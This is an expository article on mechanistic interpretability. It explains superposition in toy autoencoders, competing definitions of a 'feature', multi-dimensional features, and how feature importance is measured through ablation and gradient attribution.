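# Feature importance, sparsity and correlation in neural network representations

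## Background: features, directions and the toy autoencoder

At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a list of numbers whose fixed length is the layer's width. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input worth representing, such as whether a sentence is in French, whether a photograph shows a wheel, or which of several million people a passage mentions. There are usually far more features than numbers in the list. How a layer represents many features with so few numbers is a central question of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

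Importance, sparsity and correlation explain much of how a network represents features. A feature's importance is how much an error on it adds to the loss, the number that training reduces. Its sparsity is the share of inputs on which it is absent. Two features are correlated if they are active together more or less often than expected by chance. Much of the theory relating these quantities grew out of a very small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

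### Neurons and directions

A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers for each input, called its activations, which can be drawn as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. Some neurons respond to one kind of thing, such as curves at one orientation in vision networks. Many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

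The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents features along overlapping directions, typically because it has more features than dimensions, and later layers can still read the features back. But neurons can also be polysemantic when feature directions don't overlap. For example, if two features each drive a different neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic. Each unit of the first feature then adds 0.71 to both neurons, while each unit of the second subtracts 0.71 from the first neuron and adds 0.71 to the second. The two directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement without loss. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the choice of axes affects what a neuron responds to but not the angles between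 features. Olah (2023) sets the rotated case aside as trivial for the same reason in *Distributed Representations*.

Whether we should expect features to align with individual neurons depends on the layer. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, which can encourage features to align with them. Word embeddings and the residual stream of a transformer (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) have no such function, so we shouldn't expect their individual coordinates to be meaningful.

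Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise. They imagine a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average cross-entropy loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the set-up contains no superposition.

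Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasizes this distinction. It also cites evidence that few neurons have a simple meaning. The language model GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. A neuron can fail that test without being polysemantic, though, if its meaning is obscure. The post's author still expects superposition to account for a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers see, and has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real network.

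### The linear representation hypothesis

Talk of feature directions presupposes that features are directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network gives each feature a fixed direction in activation space and that the directions of the features present add up. If feature i has value x_i on some input, and w_i is its direction, then the activation vector is roughly

h ≈ x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n

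The hypothesis is only that the network stores features linearly. Computing a feature, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, may take many nonlinear layers. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect linear storage. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step, which it could not do with most other formats.

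The best-known illustration dates from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The pattern often fails for other analogies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used set of word vectors scored 75 percent on an early collection of such analogies and under 30 percent on a larger one.

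Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks store the position of a word on concentric shells. The weak form is hard to refute because no single counterexample contradicts it. A result can also depend on how the researcher describes the feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (readouts that a researcher fits to the activations) distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99 percent.

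A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, which seems right. There is a separate dispute about what should count as a feature. The toy model avoids both problems because the experimenter supplies the features and builds in the linear storage.

### The toy autoencoder

Nobody has the true list of features for a trained network, so we can't check whether and how the network represents each one. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the features themselves. Their input is a vector x of n numbers, each of which is one feature. One can think of x as the activations of an imagined, much larger network that has a neuron for every feature, and of the toy model as a narrower layer that has to represent the same features.

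Each x_i is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The activation probability p is usually the same for all features, and 1 − p is called the sparsity. In the basic version the features are independent, so any two are active together on a fraction p² of inputs. Experimenters introduce correlation by making the draws depend on one another.

The encoder squeezes the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n:

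h = Wx

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its column i is the feature direction w_i. Multiplying by W therefore does exactly what the linear representation hypothesis describes: it scales each direction by the value of its feature and adds up the results. The decoder then tries to recover the input:

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

The transposed matrix W^T takes the dot product of h with each feature direction, b adds a constant, called a bias, to each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Using the same matrix to encode and decode makes clear which direction represents which feature. A bias can supply the average value as a best guess for a feature the model does not store, and a negative bias can cancel small amounts of noise in a stored feature.

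Training adjusts W and b to minimise a weighted squared error, summed over inputs and features:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i, a number that the experimenter picks in this model. In one standard run with 20 features and five dimensions, I_i = 0.7^i, so each feature is 70 percent as important as the one before it. Some of the other choices are conveniences. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary and think an exponential or power law would be just as natural. Language models also don't train on squared error, which matters given the one-neuron example above.

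### Overlaps and interference

Together, the two halves of the model compute ReLU(W^T W x + b). The matrix W^T W determines how much each input feature contributes to each output before the bias and ReLU are applied. It has one row and one column per feature, and the entry for features i and j is the dot product of w_i and w_j. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a feature's direction, which is near 1 if the model stores the feature fully and 0 if it drops it. An off-diagonal entry is zero when the two directions are at right angles, positive when the angle between them is smaller than a right angle, and negative when it is larger.

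Without a bias, perfect reconstruction would require the table to be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. This is impossible when n exceeds m, since W^T W has rank at most m. The table is also convenient because rotating all the feature directions together leaves every entry unchanged. It therefore records the geometry of the features but not the rotations that make neurons polysemantic.

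Reading along one row gives the reconstruction of one feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

x'_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term is the signal, the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with w_i. An absent feature contributes nothing, whatever its direction, so sparsity reduces interference.

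A linear probe can recover a feature exactly even when the feature's direction overlaps with another's, provided the probe's direction can differ from the storage direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not at right angles. A "cat" probe perpendicular to "happy" and a "happy" probe perpendicular to "cat" recover both features exactly. This does not work for three features in a plane, none of them parallel, because no direction in the plane is perpendicular to two of them at once. With more features than dimensions, a linear readout of independent features always has some interference.

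### Five features in two dimensions

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues give a model five features of different importance and two dimensions to represent them in, and vary only the sparsity. When the features are dense, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores all but the least important feature, as two antipodal pairs. The features in each pair share one dimension and point in opposite directions. At 90 percent sparsity, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

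In the pentagon, a negative bias and the ReLU can remove the interference from a single active feature, but they make weak features come back too small. Suppose the five directions all have length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31; the remaining pairs are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the five readouts before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU correctly sets the two negative readouts to 0, but the two neighbours still have positive readouts although they are inactive. Removing these takes a negative bias, which also lowers the first feature's readout. Lengthening the directions makes up for part of the loss. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature at full strength comes back as 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a lone feature at half strength comes back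 as only 0.28.

The reconstruction can fail when two or more features are active at once. Suppose the first and third features both have value 1, with directions of length 1 and no bias. The model outputs 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for the second feature, which is absent but whose direction lies between theirs. The effect of such errors depends on how often features are active together. At 90 percent sparsity, 59 percent of inputs contain no active feature, 33 percent contain exactly one, and 8 percent contain two or more. With fully dense features, every input contains all five, and the pentagon would be useless.

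Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the paper's basic experiments, so the effect is not in doubt. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks too, but they are much less sure that the tidy geometric shapes will.

### Why a linear model keeps only the top m features

Remove the ReLU from the decoder and superposition disappears, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula that they adapt from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks. Up to a constant factor, the loss of the linear model is

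Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_j · w_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second grows as their directions overlap, and because it squares the overlaps, a negative overlap adds as much loss as a positive one of the same size. With two features and one dimension, dropping the second feature gives a loss of I_2. Storing both at full length in opposite directions brings the first sum to zero, but their overlap of −1 makes the total loss I_1 + I_2. Shorter directions lower that total, but no choice of lengths brings it below the smaller of the two importances, which the model can reach by dropping the less important feature. The same holds for any n and m. With distinct importances, the best linear solution gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest. Making every feature rarer scales both sums by the same factor,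 so sparsity doesn't change this solution.

The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero but lets positive ones through, so negative interference causes no error on an input with a single active feature. At high sparsity, most inputs with any active features have only one. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent on-off features that share one dimension as an antipodal pair. When each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, the ReLU decoder recovers 89 percent of the variance of each, and this approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder recovers 50 percent at any sparsity.

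### Older relatives, and sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which data vary most and discards the others. Prieto and colleagues cite a 1989 result that an optimal linear autoencoder does the same, with W^T W projecting the data onto the top m principal components. These components are the most important features if the toy features are independent, but mixtures of features if they are correlated. In the correlated case, interference can help reconstruction as well as harm it.

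Superposition has precursors in sparse coding and compressed sensing, two fields that deal with sparse signals. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s in work on vision and natural images, represents each signal as a sum of a few elements from a dictionary that may hold more elements than the signal has dimensions. Compressed sensing is the study of when one can recover a long vector with few nonzero entries from a smaller number of measurements. The toy autoencoder has nearly the same problem but a weaker decoder, which applies one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, whereas a compressed-sensing algorithm solves an optimisation problem for every input. However, the toy model learns its own measurement matrix, and it can leave out unimportant features to make the others easier to recover.

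Researchers who want to find the features of a real network have to infer an unknown list of directions from its activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats this as a problem of sparse dictionary learning, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. Unlike the toy model, which compresses its input, a sparse autoencoder expands an activation vector into a larger set of units called latents. It then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. An encoder with a ReLU computes those values. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the latent values, which keeps most latents at zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072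 latents, and studied one run with 4,096 in detail. Each latent is an estimate of a feature, which researchers can check against a list of true features in the toy model but not in a language model.

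## How researchers define a feature

Researchers disagree about what "feature" means in a language model. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the word can refer to a single neuron, a direction in activation space, or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour).

Some of the confusion comes from an ambiguity in the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes means something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes something in the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and what it stands for the content. In the toy model, x_i gives the content and w_i is the vehicle. In a trained network, we may find a direction without knowing what it represents, or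 have a property in mind without knowing where the network stores it.

### Any function of the input

Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and don't commit to any of them. The most permissive counts every function of the input as a feature. Under this definition, if "cat" and "car" are features, so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which seem more like mixtures of features. Elhage and colleagues think the properties that researchers actually find are special, because they look like basic abstractions for reasoning about the data and form reliably in different models.

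Admitting mixtures might seem harmless, since they carry the same information. But it changes the importance, sparsity and correlation of everything on the list. Suppose "cat" and "car" are independent features, x_1 and x_2, and each has the value 1 on 10 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest. Let s be their sum and d their difference, x_1 − x_2. Then

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 = s (w_1 + w_2)/2 + d (w_1 − w_2)/2

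The activations are the same under both descriptions, but the three quantities differ. The table uses assumed importances of 1 for "cat" and 0.2 for "car".

| | Cat and car | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | 10% and 10% | 19% and 18% |
| Co-activation expected by chance | 1% | 3.4% |
| Actual co-activation | 1% | 18% |
| Loss from an error of 1 on one feature alone | 1 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.3 |

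The sum is nonzero if either feature is present, and the difference is nonzero if exactly one is. So whenever the difference is active, the sum is active too, and two independent features have become two that nearly always occur together. (The ordinary correlation coefficient between their values is still zero, because the difference is −1 as often as it is +1.) Importance changes in a stranger way. If e_s and e_d are the errors on the sum and the difference, the loss becomes

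0.3 e_s² + 0.3 e_d² + 0.4 e_s e_d

Two features that had very unequal importance are now equally important. The last term also makes how much an error on one feature adds to the loss depend on the error on the other. The toy model's loss cannot represent this dependence because it has only one weight per feature.

In general, any invertible remixing of the feature values leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the directions change to match, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A sparsity penalty on the individual values narrows the choice, because only reorderings and changes of sign always leave the penalty unchanged too. If w_1 and w_2 are perpendicular and all directions have length 1, the penalty that sparse autoencoders use averages 0.20 per input for cat and car and 0.27 for the sum and difference, so it favours cat and car.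 This would change if cats and cars always appeared together, because the sum alone could then describe each input with one active feature instead of two. Under a sparsity penalty, what counts as a feature therefore depends partly on correlations in the data.

### A property that people can interpret

Another candidate definition restricts features to concepts that humans understand. This removes most of the odd mixtures, and much of the field uses some version of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, uses "feature" for a geometric structure in the activations that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. The paper also requires that strengthening or suppressing the structure affect the behaviour associated with the concept.

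Elhage and colleagues object that this definition excludes features we don't yet understand. If AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, relies on a chemical structure that no chemist has described, that structure should still count as a feature. The definition also makes what counts as a feature depend on the observer, whose concepts may divide up the input differently from the network's. In the Othello network, "black disc" is the obvious feature to a person, but the network stores "current player's disc" in a much more accessible form.

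It is also hard to tell which concept a direction represents. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a representation stand for cats rather than for cat-shaped things, which can't be settled by examples that fit both descriptions. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example of a plausible label that fits badly.

### A neuron in a large enough network

When Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper, they thought of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear repeatedly in capable vision models. A property that currently shares a polysemantic neuron also qualifies if it would have its own neuron in a larger network. This definition allows for features that nobody understands, and it excludes "cat plus car" as long as large networks don't dedicate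 neurons to it.

"Toy Models of Superposition" defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, and calls this definition slightly circular. The circularity comes from the words "sufficiently large". Whenever a network has polysemantic neurons, we can say that it is too small. The obvious sign that a network is large enough would be that every feature has its own neuron, but to check that, we would already need the list of features. It is also unclear how large a network to use, since a larger one might have a neuron for each breed of dog instead of a single neuron for dogs.

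Existing large models do not help much in applying this definition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet with the neurons in all preceding layers of the model. For a random set of latents, the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with each latent's had almost no resemblance to it in meaning. Either Claude 3 Sonnet is not large enough for the definition to apply, or those latents are not features.

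### A direction that satisfies a linear condition

Other researchers define features by how a network represents them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formal condition for concepts with two values, such as male and female. It uses counterfactual pairs, which are alike in every concept but one, as "king" and "queen" roughly are. The model represents the concept linearly if there is a single unit vector u such that, for every pair,

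(representation with the concept) − (representation without it) = α u, with α > 0

The length α may vary from pair to pair, but the direction may not.

Lee and colleagues discuss a related definition by Park and colleagues that has three conditions: the differences between counterfactual pairs must lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe must be able to measure the concept, and adding a vector to the activations must be able to change it. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product, the rule that determines lengths and angles, unifies these conditions. But their theory covers only a model's last layer. It also requires counterfactual pairs, and the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, has no obvious counterpart.

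Without a chosen inner product, the vector that changes a concept and the probe that measures it are different kinds of object. Yao and colleagues make this point abstractly, but a two-dimensional example also shows it. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation vector and halve the weights that read it, so that the network computes exactly what it did before. If we used (1, 1) both as the vector that inserts a concept and as the probe that measures it, the vector must now be (2, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1), which are 37 degrees apart. Anyone who refers to "the direction" of a feature should therefore specify whether they mean the one that inserts the concept or the one that measures it. The toy autoencoder uses w_i for both.

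A direction can also pass the measurement test without affecting the network's output. A layer may separate two groups of inputs cleanly, but later layers may then collapse the separation. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) treats such directions as potentially spurious features. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between forming a representation and using it. They want every claim of linearity to specify which of the two it concerns, along with the model, layer, feature and data. Otherwise researchers can always respond to a counterexample by redefining the feature.

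In a comment on the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author makes the same complaint. The comment defines a feature as a linear direction with a specific function in the model, so a mechanism that is hard to describe using such directions is evidence against the hypothesis. A vaguer definition would rescue the hypothesis, and the author calls this kind of rescue "a common move".

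### A latent found by a sparse autoencoder

In practice, "feature" often means a latent of a sparse autoencoder. This definition is easy to apply and doesn't require naming the concepts in advance. Latents were also significantly more interpretable than neurons, on average, in one test in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The language model Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict activations it had not seen.

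However, the same activations have many such decompositions, so *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the resulting features as underdetermined. The experimenter's choices, including the number of latents, affect how fine-grained the latents are, and one latent in a small autoencoder may correspond to several in a larger one. The definition also makes evaluating the method circular, because an autoencoder cannot find the wrong features if features are whatever it finds. It seems better to treat latents as estimates of features, and to recognize that correlation and sparsity in the data can distort these estimates.

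Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can study an organism, its organs or its cells without any of these being the only real level, and they think the best way to divide a network likewise depends on whether the aim is to control it, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Their argument is persuasive about granularity, since "dog" and "spaniel" can both be useful features. But it complicates the study of importance, sparsity and correlation. "Dog" is active more often than "spaniel", and "spaniel" is never active without "dog", so a measurement means little until researchers specify which list of features they are using.

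### Features that need more than one dimension

All the definitions so far leave it open whether a feature's value is a single number. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, let it be a list of several numbers, and then ask when such a feature is more than a bundle of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts of either of these kinds:

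- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are their example.
- The parts are never active together. An example is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis, so that only one coordinate at a time is nonzero.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. Points spread around a circle are an example, since their two coordinates are the cosine and sine of an angle and are far from independent. Knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Real activations rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores that measure how close a feature is to being reducible.

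To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder latents that pointed in similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In both models, they changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about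 the other day or month. When they tried positions off the circle in Mistral, the answers depended mainly on the angle. Mistral also places "very early on Monday" a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time as continuous.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing days or months at random. So finding a geometric shape in a model's representations is weak evidence that the model can use it.

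The circles don't refute the linear representation hypothesis if we let a feature occupy a plane instead of a line, as both Engels and colleagues and Yao and colleagues accept. But this choice affects how many features we count, how often they activate and how they correlate. Suppose each weekday appears on 1 percent of inputs and no two appear together. We can count seven mutually exclusive features with an activation probability of 1 percent each, or one two-dimensional feature with an activation probability of 7 percent. The seven features are negatively correlated with one another, while the two-dimensional description treats those correlations as structure within a single feature.

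It is unclear how common multi-dimensional features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret and don't know whether the others are rare, have more than two dimensions or were missed by their search. Their definition is purely statistical, so it isn't enough to determine whether a model treats a feature as a unit.

### Is it there, or how much?

The months can form a circle in a network's representations simply because of how words co-occur in text, so a circle does not always mean that the network is calculating with angles. To separate the two cases, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can recover, such as whether the current word is "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear readout can recover, such as a longitude.

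With presence-coding features, an arrangement such as "March" lying between "February" and "April" has to come from correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions. Value-coding features produce such arrangements through the values themselves. For example, if a network stores the latitude and longitude of every city, plotting the cities along those two directions produces a map, even if their names rarely occur together.

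Prieto and colleagues tested this on two tasks whose inputs had no correlations to exploit. In one, a small network learned to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. In the other, a network was given two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and had to classify their relative position as one of eight compass directions. For example, Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once across the training and validation data.

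The addition network's embeddings (the vectors it learned for each number) formed circles along directions for sines and cosines. For the map network, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the coordinates of some cities, and it predicted the coordinates of the held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. They then removed parts of the embeddings to see which parts the networks needed.

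| Accuracy | City map | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Only the value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Keeping only the value-coding directions, which meant replacing more than 90 percent of the embedding's dimensions with their averages, lowered each network's performance by about five or six percentage points. So both networks rely mostly on a few stored quantities. However, the networks are small and their tasks reward exactly this solution, and Prieto and colleagues leave open how to tell the two kinds of structure apart in more complex models.

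The distinction also affects what sparsity means. In the toy autoencoder, x_i represents both presence and value. It is zero when the feature is absent, and otherwise its size indicates how much of the feature there is. But a city at longitude 0 still has a longitude, so counting nonzero values of longitude would give a misleading activation probability. A better measure would be the share of inputs that mention a place.

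### Six levels of claim

Even when researchers agree on a definition, "the network has this feature" can mean several things. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim:

1. **Representation.** Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a chosen baseline that does not use them.
2. **Accessibility.** A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated error.
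3. **Identification.** A method recovers the feature's direction from the activations, apart from its sign and length.
4. **Functional substitution.** Replacing the activations with their reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour.
5. **Causal deployment.** Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness.** An explanation in terms of features correctly predicts the effects of changes that played no part in fitting it.

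The levels don't form a strict hierarchy, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the next. For example, an antipodal pair of on-off features passes level 1 but fails level 2 if the decoder must be linear and the tolerance is strict, because a linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each feature.

A feature can pass level 2 and fail level 3 even when the readout is perfect. Suppose two independent features have normally distributed values with the same variance, and the network stores them along perpendicular directions of equal length. Anyone who knows the directions can read off both values exactly. But the activations are distributed the same way in every direction, so any other perpendicular pair fits the data equally well, and no method can find the original pair from the activations alone. Sparse features are easier to identify because most of their activations lie along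 the feature directions.

The cat and car example shows how a description can pass level 4 and fail level 5. Rewriting the activations in terms of the sum and difference of the two features reproduces them exactly, so behaviour cannot change. If only a cat is present, the sum and difference are both 1. If a researcher then sets the sum to zero, the cat feature becomes 1/2 and the car feature becomes −1/2, a combination that no input produces. If later layers read cat and car separately, this change will not have the effect one would expect from removing a single meaningful feature.

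Good scores on common tests of sparse autoencoders don't establish level 3 either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which researchers kept the autoencoders' directions near their random starting points during training, and the autoencoders still scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests.

The evidence for the weekday circle in Mistral 7B is good at level 5, because moving the activation around the circle changes the answer. Level 6 would also require an explanation of how the model gets from "Monday" and "two" to "Wednesday", and that explanation would have to correctly predict what happens when someone disturbs the intermediate steps.

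## Measuring how important a feature is

In the toy autoencoder, a feature's importance is a weight that the experimenter sets in the loss. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) uses a plain squared error, which gives every feature the same weight. A language model's loss has no such weights, so researchers have to measure importance. In practice, they measure either how much a feature contributes to the variance of the activations or its causal effect, which is how much removing the feature changes the model's output.

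### Variance and effect can disagree

If feature directions have length 1 and overlap little, a feature's contribution to the variance is roughly the probability that it is active times its mean squared value when active. This estimate leaves out the square of the feature's mean over all inputs, which is negligible for rare features. A feature that contributes little variance can still have a large effect on the output. The table compares two invented features.

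| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | 20% | 0.1% |
| Value when active | 2 | 1 |
| Probability times squared value | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Rise in loss if removed, on inputs where it is active | 0.01 | 5 |
| Rise in loss if removed, averaged over all inputs | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The rare feature scores 800 times lower than the common one on the first measure, but removing it does 2.5 times as much damage on average, and 500 times as much on the inputs where it occurs. An autoencoder trained on squared error with too few latents to represent both would keep the common feature and drop the rare one.

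Features in trained networks can also have the same role in the output but very different variance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. A linear classifier in the last layer reads out both properties, but the easy one accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in that layer's input and the hard one for about 5 percent. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that the order in which a network learns features also affects their variance, so variance depends partly on how training went.

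Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random perturbations to activations in language models and found only a weak correlation between the size of a perturbation and the change in loss. The effect could vary up to a thousandfold depending on the perturbation's direction.

The most extreme mismatch comes from massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that, because of them, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied. The paper's autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

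### Ablation

The most direct way to measure a causal effect is ablation: run the model, remove the feature, and run the model again. If the activation vector is h and feature i contributes x_i w_i to it, then the effect on one input is

M(h − x_i w_i) − M(h)

where M is a number computed from the model's output, such as the loss or the log-probability of the correct answer. Researchers then average over inputs. When the features are latents of a sparse autoencoder, they usually add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that only the chosen latent changes.

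Researchers can measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero, to its average value, or to the value it takes on a different prompt. The last method is called activation patching. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They run the model on the first prompt, set one latent to its value on the second, and measure how far the model's preference moves from "is" to "are".

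Ablation requires one extra forward pass per feature per input, which is practical for a short list of latents but not for a whole model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B, so testing each one would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

### Activation times gradient

Gradient attribution, also called attribution patching, estimates all these effects at once. Suppose an intervention changes the activation vector by δ. The Taylor expansion of the output is

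M(h + δ) = M(h) + ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M is the gradient, which gives the slope of M in every direction, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Zero ablation means δ = −x_i w_i. If we drop every term after the gradient, the estimated effect is

M(h − x_i w_i) − M(h) ≈ −x_i (w_i · ∇M)

The score is therefore the feature's activation times the gradient along its direction, with a minus sign because the feature is being removed. One forward pass gives all the activations and one backward pass gives the gradient. Computing each feature's score then requires only a dot product. Patching in values from a second prompt requires one more forward pass.

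The activation and gradient have to be multiplied on each input before averaging. Suppose that on 1 percent of inputs a feature has the value 1 and the gradient along its direction is 2, and that both are 0 on all other inputs. The average of the products is 0.02, but the product of the averages is 0.0002, a hundred times too small. The difference is the covariance between activation and gradient, which Guo, Li and Chen (2026) derive in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. They note that it can be larger than the product of the averages for latents that rarely fire.

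If M is linear in the activations, the dropped terms are zero and the score is exact. It fails worst under saturation, when the output has levelled off and the gradient is nearly flat. Attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier word, are a common case. When only one word's score x varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. Take M = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and x = 6:

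- **True ablation.** The weight is 0.998 at x = 6 and 0.5 at x = 0, so removing the feature changes it by −0.498.
- **Gradient attribution.** The slope at x = 6 is 0.0025, which gives −0.015. This is about a thirtieth of the true effect.
- **Second-order estimate.** Including the next Taylor term gives −0.059, which is still far too small because the curve is almost straight around x = 6.

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the slope over the whole path from the original value to the replacement. Marks and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points. In the example, these are x = 0, 0.6 and so on up to 5.4. The average slope at these points is 0.095, which gives an estimate of −0.57. This is about 15 percent too large, but using more points reduces the error. The method needs a backward pass for every point, and more when the features lie in successive layers.

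Importance estimates can also be wrong when a feature's effects nearly cancel. A feature can raise the output directly and lower it through a later layer. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99 and the total 0.01, which is ten times too small.

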